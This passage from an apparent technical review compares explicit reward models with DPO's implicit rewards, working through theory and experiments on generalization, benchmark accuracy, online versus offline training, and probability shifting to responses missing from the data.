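Under these conditions both rewards fit the training data perfectly. But on pairs whose two responses never appeared in training, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50 percent at every training step. Training never changes the weights of a token that is missing from the data. The probabilities of two such tokens can both rise or fall, as in the example, but their ratio stays the same as in the reference model. Their implicit rewards are therefore always tied, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

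The explicit model has no such barrier. Its weights converge in direction to the max-margin separator, the set of weights that separates preferred from dispreferred training responses by the widest margin. After enough training, it correctly ranks every new pair that the separator ranks correctly. The theorem does not determine how many pairs that is, which depends on how well the language model's representations capture the quality people are judging.

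The explicit reward is also more constrained in how it can fit the data. In this setting, the explicit model applies one set of weights to every response, while the implicit reward has a separate set for each token. The implicit reward can therefore fit "yes" and "no" without determining how it ranks "sure" and "never". So the reward class and the policy class don't match here, even though both rewards start from the same network, and the more constrained reward generalizes better.

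The assumptions make the theorem an extreme case. Responses of normal length share many tokens with the training data, and normal training also changes the hidden representations, so learning about "yes" can affect "sure" indirectly. Razin and colleagues note that when the representations change, the terms they derived remain, but extra terms appear that depend on the network's design and are harder to interpret. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much of the effect remains in practice.

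### New prompts with familiar answers

An earlier analysis of DPO, Im and Li's *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024), had a more favorable result. Im and Li also began with one-token responses and fixed representations, but they studied how DPO handles new prompts when the possible answers stay the same. In their equations, the effect of a training pair on a new pair is proportional to the similarity of the two prompts' representations, multiplied by a factor that depends on the answers. This factor is 2 if both pairs have the same preferred and dispreferred answers, and 0 if they have no answers in common.

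Training a model with DPO to prefer "yes" to "no" for one cautious statement about investing also helps it answer "yes" to a similar statement. Im and Li modeled prompts as clusters, with two clusters for each concept, such as statements that express risk aversion and statements that express the opposite. All prompts in a cluster share the same preferred answer and the same dispreferred answer. They proved that after a limited amount of DPO training, the model ranks all the training pairs correctly and, with high probability, makes few errors on new prompts from the same clusters.

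Im and Li's simplified bound on the error rate is 2KQ² · exp(−Q^(1/4)/6), where K is the number of concepts and Q is the number of training prompts per cluster. Even with one concept, this falls below 1 only when Q is above about 5 billion. They also derived a tighter bound, but the analysis is more useful for its qualitative predictions than for estimating error. For example, it predicts that DPO learns more slowly as the number of concepts grows. When they trained all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on between 1 and 16 personality traits, the margin on new statements did grow more slowly with more traits.

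Im and Li's equation also gives zero influence when two pairs share no answers, which agrees with the later theorem on unseen tokens, although the two analyses hold different things constant. The favorable case resembles moderation or classification, where a model chooses between a few standard replies. In open-ended chat, whole answers almost never recur, though parts of them do.

### Paraphrases and translations

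Razin and colleagues tested both situations with statements from the collection of personality traits that Im and Li used. They wrote four responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained four models, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, to prefer agreement on 80 prompts, this time updating the whole network.

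With the original wordings, both rewards ranked every pair correctly, including pairs for 40 new prompts. Im and Li expect DPO to generalize in this case. Razin and colleagues then replaced the responses with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only about 2 percent correctly, on both training and new prompts.

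The theorem predicts 50 percent, so 2 percent means that the implicit reward had learned to favor the wrong responses. A possible reason is that two of the four disagreeing responses in the training data begin with "My", as do the agreeing paraphrases. DPO lowers the probability of "My" as an opening word, which could lower the agreeing paraphrase's score. With only four wordings on each side, the opening words predict the label as well as the meaning does, and the implicit reward seems to have relied on the words. The effect should be smaller in real datasets, where the wording varies much more.

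In the next experiment, Razin and colleagues trained rewards from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of ordinary chat data. They tested these rewards on 200 held-out pairs and on versions of those pairs whose responses GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. To test the rewards on different subjects, they used math and code pairs from RewardBench, a widely used test suite for reward models, and pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

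| Test after training on UltraFeedback | Explicit reward model (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased responses | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| French responses | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Spanish responses | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| *Average for the three token-level shifts* | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
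| *Average for the three domain shifts* | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The explicit model did better than the implicit reward on the original responses and on all three rewordings. Razin and colleagues suggest that ordinary held-out pairs are a mild token-level shift, since they resemble the training pairs in content but use different words. The translations fit the theory less well. French and Spanish share fewer words with the English training data than the paraphrases do, yet the gap was 10.8 points for paraphrases and only 2.9 for French, so word overlap alone doesn't determine the size of the gap. Translation made the explicit model worse, while the implicit reward did slightly better on French and Spanish than on English paraphrases.

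The implicit reward had the higher average on new subjects because it led by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics and 8 points on code. The two were level on RewardMATH. The theory predicts that the explicit model loses its particular advantage when the content changes along with the words, but not that the implicit reward takes the lead.

### Training on mathematics

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 training pairs from RewardMATH. Both rewards reached about 97 percent accuracy on held-out pairs, so a developer who checked only held-out accuracy would have had no reason to prefer one to the other. On the RewardBench mathematics pairs, which now counted as a token-level shift, the explicit model scored 98.8 percent and the implicit reward 51.5 percent, by far the largest gap in their experiments on real data.

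On chat and code, the domain shifts in this setting, the implicit reward averaged 51.7 percent and the explicit model 50.5. The implicit reward led only because of code, where it scored 74.0 percent and the explicit model 60.4. Both scored below 50 percent on the UltraFeedback pairs and their three rewordings. The explicit model was slightly ahead there, but that means little, because neither had learned anything useful about which chat response people prefer from learning to recognize correct mathematics.

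The strongest result for the explicit model and the strongest for the implicit one both come from the same 200 RewardBench mathematics pairs, so a large part of the evidence for each rests on one small set. The implicit reward ranked these pairs much better than the explicit model did after training on chat, and much worse after training on mathematics. Whether a test set counts as a token-level shift or a domain shift depends on the training data.

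### Which part of the design causes the gap

Explicit and implicit rewards differ in other ways that might explain these results. An explicit model normally uses only the representation at the end of the response, which can reflect the whole text. An implicit reward adds up contributions from every token, including early ones where the meaning is still unclear. It also subtracts the log-probability under the reference model, which an explicit model never uses.

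Razin and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to train an explicit reward model that averages its representations over all response tokens, and an implicit reward model with no reference model. Neither change closed the gap. They also tested generative reward models, which score a response by the probability that the language model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. After training on UltraFeedback, these averaged 66.6 percent on the rewordings, almost the same as the explicit models. After training on mathematics, they scored 91.8 percent on the RewardBench mathematics pairs.

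A generative reward model also takes its score from a token probability, but it always uses the probability of "Yes", whatever the response says. Its result therefore suggests that the weakness of implicit rewards comes from basing the score on the probabilities of the response's own words. A developer could keep the language model's output layer and still avoid most of the problem by having the model judge the response.

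Razin and colleagues also found that explicit reward models leave larger gaps, on average, between the scores of paired responses. They measured each gap as the absolute difference between the two rewards, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards to remove the effect of scale. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the average gap was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit rewards, and explicit models had the larger average in every category they tested. Earlier theoretical work had shown that reinforcement learning progresses slowly when a reward model gives a policy's responses nearly equal scores, so larger gaps should make an explicit reward easier to optimize.

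A large gap between the rewards for two responses helps only if the reward model ranks them correctly. The gap is an absolute difference, so it is just as large when the model prefers the worse response. On RewardBench mathematics after chat training, the explicit models had an average gap of 1.09 and an accuracy of 51.3 percent. A policy trained on such scores would get a strong signal with almost no information about which answer is correct.

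### Conflicting results on new datasets

Both main studies found that an implicit reward ranks responses less well than an explicit reward model when the responses change but the task stays much the same. Their results differ for familiar data and new subjects. On familiar data, Lin and colleagues found the two nearly equal, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues also found the explicit model ahead on almost every unfamiliar dataset, whereas Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward ahead on average under domain shift.

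The amount of training data probably explains much of the first disagreement. Lin and colleagues trained on datasets of roughly 20,000 to more than 100,000 pairs, for one or two passes. Razin and colleagues used 1,000 or 2,000 pairs for five passes, until both rewards ranked over 99 percent of the training pairs correctly. If an implicit reward has to learn about words more or less one at a time, a larger dataset should help it more, since fewer of the words in a new response will be unfamiliar. When Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model's lead in distribution was 2.7 points for Gemma-2B, 2.6 for Gemma-7B and zero for Mistral-7B. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern at other learning rates and values of β, but neither study tested the effect of data directly by varying only the amount.

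The second disagreement is partly about what counts as a shift. Most of the unfamiliar datasets in the first study contain general conversation, so they differ more in the style and source of their responses than in subject. By the later study's definitions, these differences are closer to token-level shifts, where the explicit model does better in both studies.

That doesn't resolve everything, because both studies also used RewardBench, whose reasoning category is made up of mathematics and code. In the table, the Gemma-2B results come from Lin and colleagues, and the six-model averages come from Razin and colleagues.

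| Model and training data | RewardBench test | Explicit reward model (%) | Implicit reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, all of UltraFeedback | Reasoning | 83.0 | 71.7 |
| Gemma-2B, HH-RLHF | Reasoning | 70.3 | 65.0 |
| Gemma-2B, Chatbot Arena | Reasoning | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| Six models, 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs | Mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| Six models, 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs | Code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

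The two studies disagree about which kind of reward ranks responses better in new domains, even when both use UltraFeedback as the training data. Within the first study, the result also reverses when the training dataset changes. The evidence that implicit rewards do better in new domains is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they do worse with new wordings, a result that appears consistently in both studies and has a mechanism to explain it. Razin and colleagues leave open whether implicit rewards reliably do better under some conditions, and why.

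### Evidence from later benchmarks

Two benchmarks compare released models of both kinds, and they also reach opposite results. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of very similar responses, one of which contains an error. It includes short, detailed and heavily formatted versions of each response to test whether style misleads the reward. It compares explicit reward models with DPO-trained models from the Tulu 2.5 family, matched by training dataset.

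| Training dataset | Explicit reward model (%) | Implicit reward (%) | Policy's log-probability alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues credit the reference model, because accuracy fell below the explicit model's when they left it out. But DPO trains the ratio between the policy's probabilities and the reference model's, so one would expect the policy's probabilities alone to rank pairs badly. The drop shows that a DPO-trained model needs its reference model to work as a scorer, but it doesn't explain why the complete implicit reward beat an explicit model.

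Another possible explanation is how the pairs were built. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the incorrect response replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". An explicit reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. A model that scores responses by their overall representation will give similar scores to similar texts, which helps with paraphrases but hurts when one word makes an answer wrong. Sensitivity to particular tokens could help there. The benchmark also includes a lot of math and code, where Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards ahead after training on chat. The average scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

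The explicit model does better on the more recent benchmark. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether a reward adapts to what the user wants. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles, then a prompt to suit each one, so that each response is best for one prompt and wrong for the other three. For instance, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery suits someone drafting a legal document, while a long, casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

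Zhou and Li compared the explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family with the implicit reward of the family's DPO-trained model. Both models are based on Llama 3.1 8B. The explicit model ranked 62.7 percent of pairs correctly, and the implicit reward ranked 55.4 percent correctly. The explicit model identified the best of four responses 39.3 percent of the time, compared with 31.1 percent for the implicit reward. It led in all four subject areas, by 8.7 points in chat and 5.2 in reasoning. Although the two released models share a base model, differences in their training may account for some of the gap. All the text came from language models, not real users.

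On this benchmark, a reward that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would get exactly 50 percent of pairs and 25 percent of four-way choices right. The implicit reward scored only about 5 and 6 points higher, respectively, so it adapted very little to the prompt. The explicit model adapted more but still chose the wrong response in most four-way comparisons. Even the best of the 24 reward models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested was right only 49.3 percent of the time.

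## Whether a reward is easier to learn than a policy

Developers usually want preference training to produce a policy that writes better responses, and most experiments find that training through an explicit reward model does this better than offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues, who proved that the two methods agree when their model classes match, point out that this is puzzling. An explicit reward model trained on a set of preference pairs has no information about people's preferences beyond what is in the pairs and the starting model. According to the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. The reward model's scores for the policy's new responses add no new human judgments. DPO learns directly from the same pairs, so it ought to do at least as well.

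### A controlled comparison

To check that the gap is real, Swamy and colleagues removed as many other differences as they could. They trained models from Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They first fine-tuned each model on 117,000 posts with summaries. From that checkpoint, they trained an offline DPO policy and an explicit reward model, each with one pass through the same 93,000 preference pairs.

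They used online DPO instead of PPO so both methods had the same loss and hyperparameters. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new preference pair. GPT-4o then compared each trained policy's summaries of 600 test posts with human-written ones.

| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters (%) | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters (%) |
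|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model scored about 6 points higher than one pass of offline DPO at both sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. Online DPO starting from the offline DPO policy scored 7 points higher than two offline passes at the smaller size, again with the same number of steps. A reward model could therefore improve a policy that had already trained on all the same pairs.

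The improvement doesn't seem to come from exploiting quirks of GPT-4o. In an earlier version of the paper, Swamy and colleagues also scored the policies by how well they accounted for the preference data, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. A round of online DPO improved the offline DPO policy on this measure too.

The stored pairs contain summaries from many models, while the online pairs contain the best and worst of 25 summaries from the policy itself. The 6 points therefore combine the effects of the reward model, the source of the responses and how the pairs were chosen. Reinforcement learning may also do better than online DPO with the same reward. When Shi and colleagues gave RLHF and online DPO a perfect reward and multiplied it by 0.4, 1 and 4, RLHF had a clear advantage at the larger scale.

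### Explanations from regularization, data and generalization

A natural explanation, which Tang and colleagues reached in a 2024 comparison of online and offline training, is that a policy learns more from its own responses than from those of other models. Swamy and colleagues object that the labels on the fresh responses come from a reward model trained on the old pairs. They add that, given the reward model, one could in theory calculate the optimal policy without sampling from the policy. But real training has limited computation, and fresh samples might still make the reward model's information easier to use.

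Another possibility is weak regularization, since offline losses restrain the policy only through the stored responses. Swamy and colleagues accept this as a contributing factor but give four reasons to think it isn't the whole explanation:

- Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO doesn't completely close the gap.
- SimPO, a direct method with no reference model, performs well on several benchmarks.
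- Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying close to the reference model matters little.
- Their own experiment used the same regularizer on both sides.

The last reason is weaker than the others. A regularizer's effect on a policy depends on which responses it is applied to, and online DPO applies it to responses the policy itself generates. If weak regularization caused the gap, this experiment should still have shown a gap.

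Offline training might instead face a harder optimization problem. The reason isn't obvious, since both methods use the same loss and the same number of examples, but redundant examples can sometimes save computation, just as filling in extra squares of a Sudoku makes it easier even when the original clues determine the answer. To test this, Swamy and colleagues had the policy also summarize the posts from the fine-tuning dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 percent for the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 percent for the larger one. With 600 test posts, the sampling error of a single run is about 2 points, so these gains could be noise. The test shows that extra redundant data adds little once the policy has trained on fresh summaries of 93,000 posts, but not whether those first summaries made optimization easier.

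Reward models might also make better use of varied data. Swamy and colleagues agree that they do on some problems, such as solving a maze. A reward model can learn to recognize success by comparing successful routes with almost any failed ones, but a policy needs data on which way to turn at every point. To test whether this explains the gap in summarization, they replaced the human preference data with a narrower dataset, in which the fine-tuned model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the better one. If it does, the gap should shrink with the narrower data.

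Offline DPO now had a win rate of 56.8 percent, online DPO from the fine-tuned model 58.8 percent, and online DPO from the offline DPO policy 65.2 percent. Swamy and colleagues emphasize the last result, which is 8.4 points above offline DPO, but that policy had trained for twice as many steps, and they report no two-pass offline run on this dataset. With equal training, online DPO's lead over offline DPO fell from the original 6.4 points to 2. They consider this unsurprising, because online DPO from the fine-tuned model now only relabels the same kind of summaries. The smaller lead also suggests that part of the original gap came from using other models' summaries in the offline data. This remains uncertain, because GPT-4o also replaced the human annotators.

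The explanation that held up best was that explicit reward models generalize better. Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward, and an implicit reward trained without a reference model. They first measured how much probability each assigned to people's choices in held-out pairs.

| Reward | Likelihood, 1.4 billion parameters | Likelihood, 2.8 billion parameters |
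|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit reward without a reference model | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| DPO's implicit reward | 0.526 | 0.545 |

These figures partly reflect the scale of the rewards. A DPO-trained model with a small β can rank a pair correctly and still give the right choice a probability only slightly above 0.5. A second test, best-of-N, avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking. It used each reward to select the highest-scoring of up to 25 summaries from one policy, and GPT-4o judged the selected summary. With enough summaries, the three rewards ranked in the same order as on the held-out pairs.

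Swamy and colleagues therefore left this explanation open, but they consider it incomplete because it doesn't explain why the explicit model is more accurate even on familiar data, given that all three rewards started from the same checkpoint. Razin and colleagues offer one answer in their analysis of how implicit rewards depend on the exact words of a response.

### The generation-verification gap

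Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on the idea that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Many people can tell that a summary misses an article's main point without being able to write a good summary. Computer scientists call this difference a generation-verification gap. In preference training, the reward model checks answers and the policy generates them.

A gap of this kind doesn't automatically favor RLHF. If the reward model and the policy are networks of the same design, they can represent equally many functions, so standard learning theory gives no reason to expect one to need less data than the other. Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when the network is much larger than it needs to be. They cite several lines of deep learning research that support this assumption.

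If both ideas hold, reward-model training will find a fairly simple reward that fits the pairs. The second stage then returns a policy that is optimal for this reward, so RLHF searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs equally well but are optimal only for complicated rewards. The reward model therefore reduces the number of policies to choose from, without adding information about people's preferences.

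Swamy and colleagues proved that if the policy class contains the optimal policy for every simple reward, RLHF selects whichever of those optimal policies best explains the preferences. DPO would find the same policy if developers could restrict it to the same set, but the researchers know of no practical way to do that except training a reward model and then optimizing a policy against it.

The policy is more complicated because it has to look ahead. With β = 1 and no reference model, the optimal policy chooses the next token a after a partial response s with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where

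Q(s, a) = log Σ exp( r(y) )

and the sum runs over every complete response y that begins with s followed by a. Turning r into Q is the hard part, and it is the job of reinforcement learning in RLHF. Turning Q into a policy takes only an exponential and a normalization. When DPO fits a policy to preference pairs, it is in effect trying to learn Q from them.

### Changing the difficulty of the task

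If the reward for summarization is simple, a small network should be able to learn it. Swamy and colleagues sampled summaries from a policy with 6.9 billion parameters and used reward models of different sizes to pick the best. Much smaller reward models did nearly as well as one the size of the policy. With a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, larger reward models brought no discernible improvement. Larger policies did write better summaries. These results fit the idea that a small network is enough for the reward, but limited data could also explain the plateau. All the reward models trained on the same pairs, and if the amount of data limited their accuracy, extra parameters wouldn't have helped.

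A stronger test uses tasks where generating a response is no harder than checking it, since online DPO should then lose its advantage. Swamy and colleagues created one such task by asking for two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. In the extreme case of a one-token response, the policy has no continuations to consider, and the best policy can be computed directly from the reward. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. Offline DPO raised the fine-tuned model's win rate from 6.3 percent to 21.9 percent, and a further round of online DPO raised it to only 23.2 percent. That gain was 1.3 points, compared with 9.6 points from the same extra round on full summaries for a model of the same size.

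Another experiment used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a summary also appear, in the same order, in a human-written reference summary. The reward model couldn't see the reference summaries, so to predict the score exactly it would have had to learn their text, and a network that had learned the text could write it out. Online training again lost its advantage. Offline DPO scored 0.354, a further round of online DPO scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358.

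The two-word result is the better evidence. Its stored pairs came from GPT-4o, not the policy, so online DPO should have helped if fresh samples were valuable in themselves. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the offline pairs were already the best and worst of 25 summaries from the fine-tuned model, ranked by the true metric. Offline DPO therefore had most of what online DPO normally adds, with exact labels instead of ones estimated by a reward model. Shi and colleagues cite the ROUGE-L result as support for a different claim, that online DPO can't improve much on offline DPO when the policy class is too limited.

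The theory also predicts that the gap disappears with unlimited preference data, because the pairs would then determine the right policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset and found a roughly constant gap of 10 to 12 points between offline DPO and online DPO from the fine-tuned model. They conclude that determining the policy for summarization would take far more data than they had. They may be right, but a constant gap would also fit explanations in which the amount of data doesn't matter. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the main comparison in the paper's later version gives about 6 points for the same two methods.

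### When the reward depends on only a few features

Shi and colleagues constructed a small mathematical example in which a reward takes less data to learn than a policy, even though both model classes can represent what they need to. Each response has two tokens, a and b. A vector of d features, ψ(a), describes the first token, and the true reward is

r(a, b) = β · w·ψ(a) + β · ψ₁(a, b)

where only k of the d weights in w are nonzero and ψ₁ is a single feature of the two tokens together. The reward is therefore sparse, meaning that most features have no effect on it. An explicit reward model only has to find the k weights that matter. A DPO policy has to choose the first token before it knows the second, so for each first token it must learn

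w·ψ(a) + log E[ exp( ψ₁(a, b) ) ]

where the average is over the second tokens that the reference model would write after a. This extra term depends on the reference model's habits as well as on the reward.

For example, suppose that two first tokens are equally good in themselves, that a good second token adds one point, and that β = 1. The reference model follows one of the first tokens with a good second token 90 percent of the time, and the other only 10 percent of the time. To be optimal, the policy has to raise the odds of the first option over the second by a factor of

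(0.9e + 0.1) / (0.1e + 0.9) ≈ 2.2

The reward model doesn't need this adjustment because it scores the finished response. In Shi and colleagues' construction, the policy's adjustments involve all d features, so its target is no longer sparse.

Error here is the average squared difference between the estimated and true reward gaps of the training pairs. The table gives the bounds for d = 1,000 features, of which k = 10 matter, and n preference pairs, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms.

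| Method | Order of the error | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | d/n | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Reward learning with at most k nonzero weights | (k log d)/n | 0.0069 | 0.000069 |
| Reward learning with a penalty on large weights | √((k log d)/n) | 0.083 | 0.0083 |

With 10,000 pairs, the error bound for DPO is about 14 times the bound for reward learning with at most k nonzero weights. Shi and colleagues also prove that DPO's error is at least of order d/n, but their proof requires n to be of order d² or more, which here means about a million pairs. With 10,000 pairs, 0.1 is only an upper bound on DPO's error, and the actual error might be lower.

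With a million pairs, the separation holds only for an estimator that may be impractical. An exhaustive search for the best 10 of 1,000 features would check about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations. The computationally efficient alternative penalizes large weights instead, but its bound of 0.0083 is worse than DPO's 0.001. The theorem therefore shows that preference pairs can contain enough information to learn the reward much more accurately than the policy, but not that a practical algorithm can do so with that many pairs.

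Real rewards may also be less sparse than in this example. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which an effective reward model trained on fixed features used between 4.2 and 7.5 percent of them. With 1,000 features, that level of sparsity would reduce the 14-fold difference to between 2-fold and 3.5-fold.

The advantage also requires a learning method that exploits sparsity. The standard reward-model loss doesn't enforce sparsity, so applying the theorem to ordinary RLHF means assuming, as Swamy and colleagues do, that neural networks tend to learn simple rewards anyway. The example also depends on the policy generating responses one token at a time. If the policy instead assigns probabilities to whole responses through a weighted sum of features, the reward model and the policy have the same optimal weights and need the same amount of data.

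Shi and colleagues extend the result to the final policy's quality. With a million pairs, RLHF with the sparse estimator falls short of the best policy by at most about 0.26, while DPO falls short by at least about 1, again ignoring constants. The comparison assumes the second stage of RLHF finds the best policy for the learned reward.

Shi and colleagues used GPT-2-large to train explicit and implicit rewards on between 1,000 and 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for which response is better and which is safer. They used the same training settings for both, and all the models reached at least 85 percent accuracy on the training pairs. As the number of pairs fell, the explicit reward model outperformed the implicit reward on both kinds of label.

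This experiment varied only the number of pairs, so it is more direct evidence about the amount of data than the earlier accuracy studies. It supports the claim that explicit rewards need less data, but it doesn't test whether sparsity is the reason. An implicit reward that learns about words more or less separately would also do worse with fewer pairs.

### Judging without being able to generate

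Swamy and colleagues also use the generation-verification gap to explain why implicit rewards did worse on held-out pairs. They argue that a DPO-trained model has to learn to generate in order to judge. Razin and colleagues proved that this explanation doesn't hold in general.

The implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed from the reference model, not on how high it is. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly with total probability p. If we multiply the probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β) and rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1, every correct answer has an implicit reward δ higher than every incorrect one, because the rescaling changes all the probabilities by the same factor. The implicit reward then ranks the answers perfectly, but the total probability of a correct answer is at most p · exp(δ/β).

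If p is one in a trillion, β = 0.1 and δ = 1, the probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, to roughly one in 45 million. The model can recognize every correct answer but will almost never write one. Razin and colleagues also show that if the reference model's chance of a correct answer shrinks faster than any polynomial in the length of the prompt, a model with a perfect implicit reward can still rarely write a correct answer as prompts get longer.

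Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed cycle is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard in general. Each prompt described a graph with at least one such cycle. The preferred response listed the vertices in an order that formed a Hamiltonian cycle, and the dispreferred response listed them in an order that didn't. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia-1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters.

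| Measure | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly more accurate on new graphs, although its model did not generate a correct cycle for any graph in the training or test set.

This result differs from the two-token example, where the policy had to learn about continuations, because good continuations are much rarer here. In the construction with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success, almost every partial answer is very unlikely to end correctly, so the policy can stay close to the reference model for most of the response and change its probabilities only near the end, when it can check whether the answer is correct. In the two-token example, the first token strongly affected the chance of a good ending,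 so the policy had to adjust its first choice as well. DPO may therefore need extra data to learn about continuations in some tasks, but it doesn't always have to learn to generate good responses to judge them.

Razin and colleagues therefore refute one explanation for the lower accuracy of implicit rewards. Their experiment doesn't test whether training through a reward model leads to a better final policy, because it measured ranking and included no policy trained against the explicit reward. Their DPO-trained model shows how much better a model can be at judging answers than at generating them after direct training. Reinforcement learning might not have helped with this puzzle either, because it can't reinforce correct cycles if the policy never writes one.

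Summarization is different, because some of the policy's summaries are better than others and a good judge can find them. Swamy and colleagues had a DPO-trained model choose among its own summaries by implicit reward, and the chosen summaries had a higher win rate than its usual output. The model was better at judging summaries than writing them, so offline DPO had not made full use of what the model learned. The explicit reward model was even better at choosing among the same summaries.

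## What the direct loss leaves undecided about responses missing from the data

An offline direct loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy gives to the responses in the stored pairs. In open-ended text, nearly all the probability belongs to responses that no annotator compared, because a particular 100-token response has a probability of only about 10⁻³⁰ if each of its tokens has a probability of one half. Training also changes how probability is divided among the uncompared responses, but the loss doesn't measure that division.

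Reward-model training has the same gap, because its loss sets no target for the score of any response outside the same pairs. RLHF differs in its second stage, where the KL penalty also applies to responses missing from the data. How much this helps depends on how large the penalty and the reward model's errors are.

### Different policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃. The data compare only y₁ with y₂, and the reference model gives those two equal probabilities. The DPO margin depends only on the ratio of π(y₁) to π(y₂), so the loss stays the same if both are halved and y₃ receives the freed probability. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the problem as having two probabilities to learn but only one equation.

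Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible responses and contradictory labels. People preferred y₁ to y₂ in one comparison and y₂ to y₁ in another, and nobody judged y₃. The loss is lowest when y₁ and y₂ are equally likely. Listing the probabilities of the three responses in order, the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) both reach this minimum, and (0, 0, 1) reaches it as a limit. The first policy always gives a response that people compared, while the other two almost always give y₃.

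They also prove that a direct loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on missing responses, under two conditions:

- Some change to the log-probabilities of the stored responses leaves the difference within every pair the same.
- Every prompt has at least one response that is missing from the data.

The proof makes such a change, lowering the probability of at least one stored response, and gives the freed probability to a missing one. The second condition almost always holds. The first can always be met by lowering the probability of every stored response to a prompt by the same factor, although Rafailov and colleagues consider it harder to meet and offer contradictory labels as a case that meets it. Contradictory labels matter because they give DPO's loss a minimum at a finite margin, which it lacks when y₁ always wins.

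Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a tree-shaped toy task with 27 possible sequences, each made of three choices among three options. The network first learned from three demonstrations, then from a single preference pair made from two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to unseen sequences, concentrating it on only a few. The pattern was similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. The results were noisy, and repeated DPO runs spread the probability differently, as expected when the loss doesn't choose between solutions. The experiment didn't include an explicit reward model, so it can't show whether RLHF would have avoided the problem.

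*Rethinking DPO* (2025) likewise found that the combined probability of the two responses in a pair gradually fell during DPO training, and attributes this to both the form of the loss and the use of offline data. Accuracy on preference pairs doesn't reflect this decline. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, the ratio between two responses can shift in favor of the preferred one while both become less likely.

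### A counterexample that depends on a zero

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that RLHF's KL penalty rules out some of DPO's bad solutions. They prove that every policy RLHF can reach also minimizes the DPO loss, then give a DPO solution that RLHF cannot reach. In their example, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the data contain one pair, which prefers y₁ to y₂. Any policy that gives y₁ some probability and y₂ none minimizes the DPO loss, including (0.1, 0, 0.9). RLHF can't produce that policy, because the optimal RLHF policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at zero.

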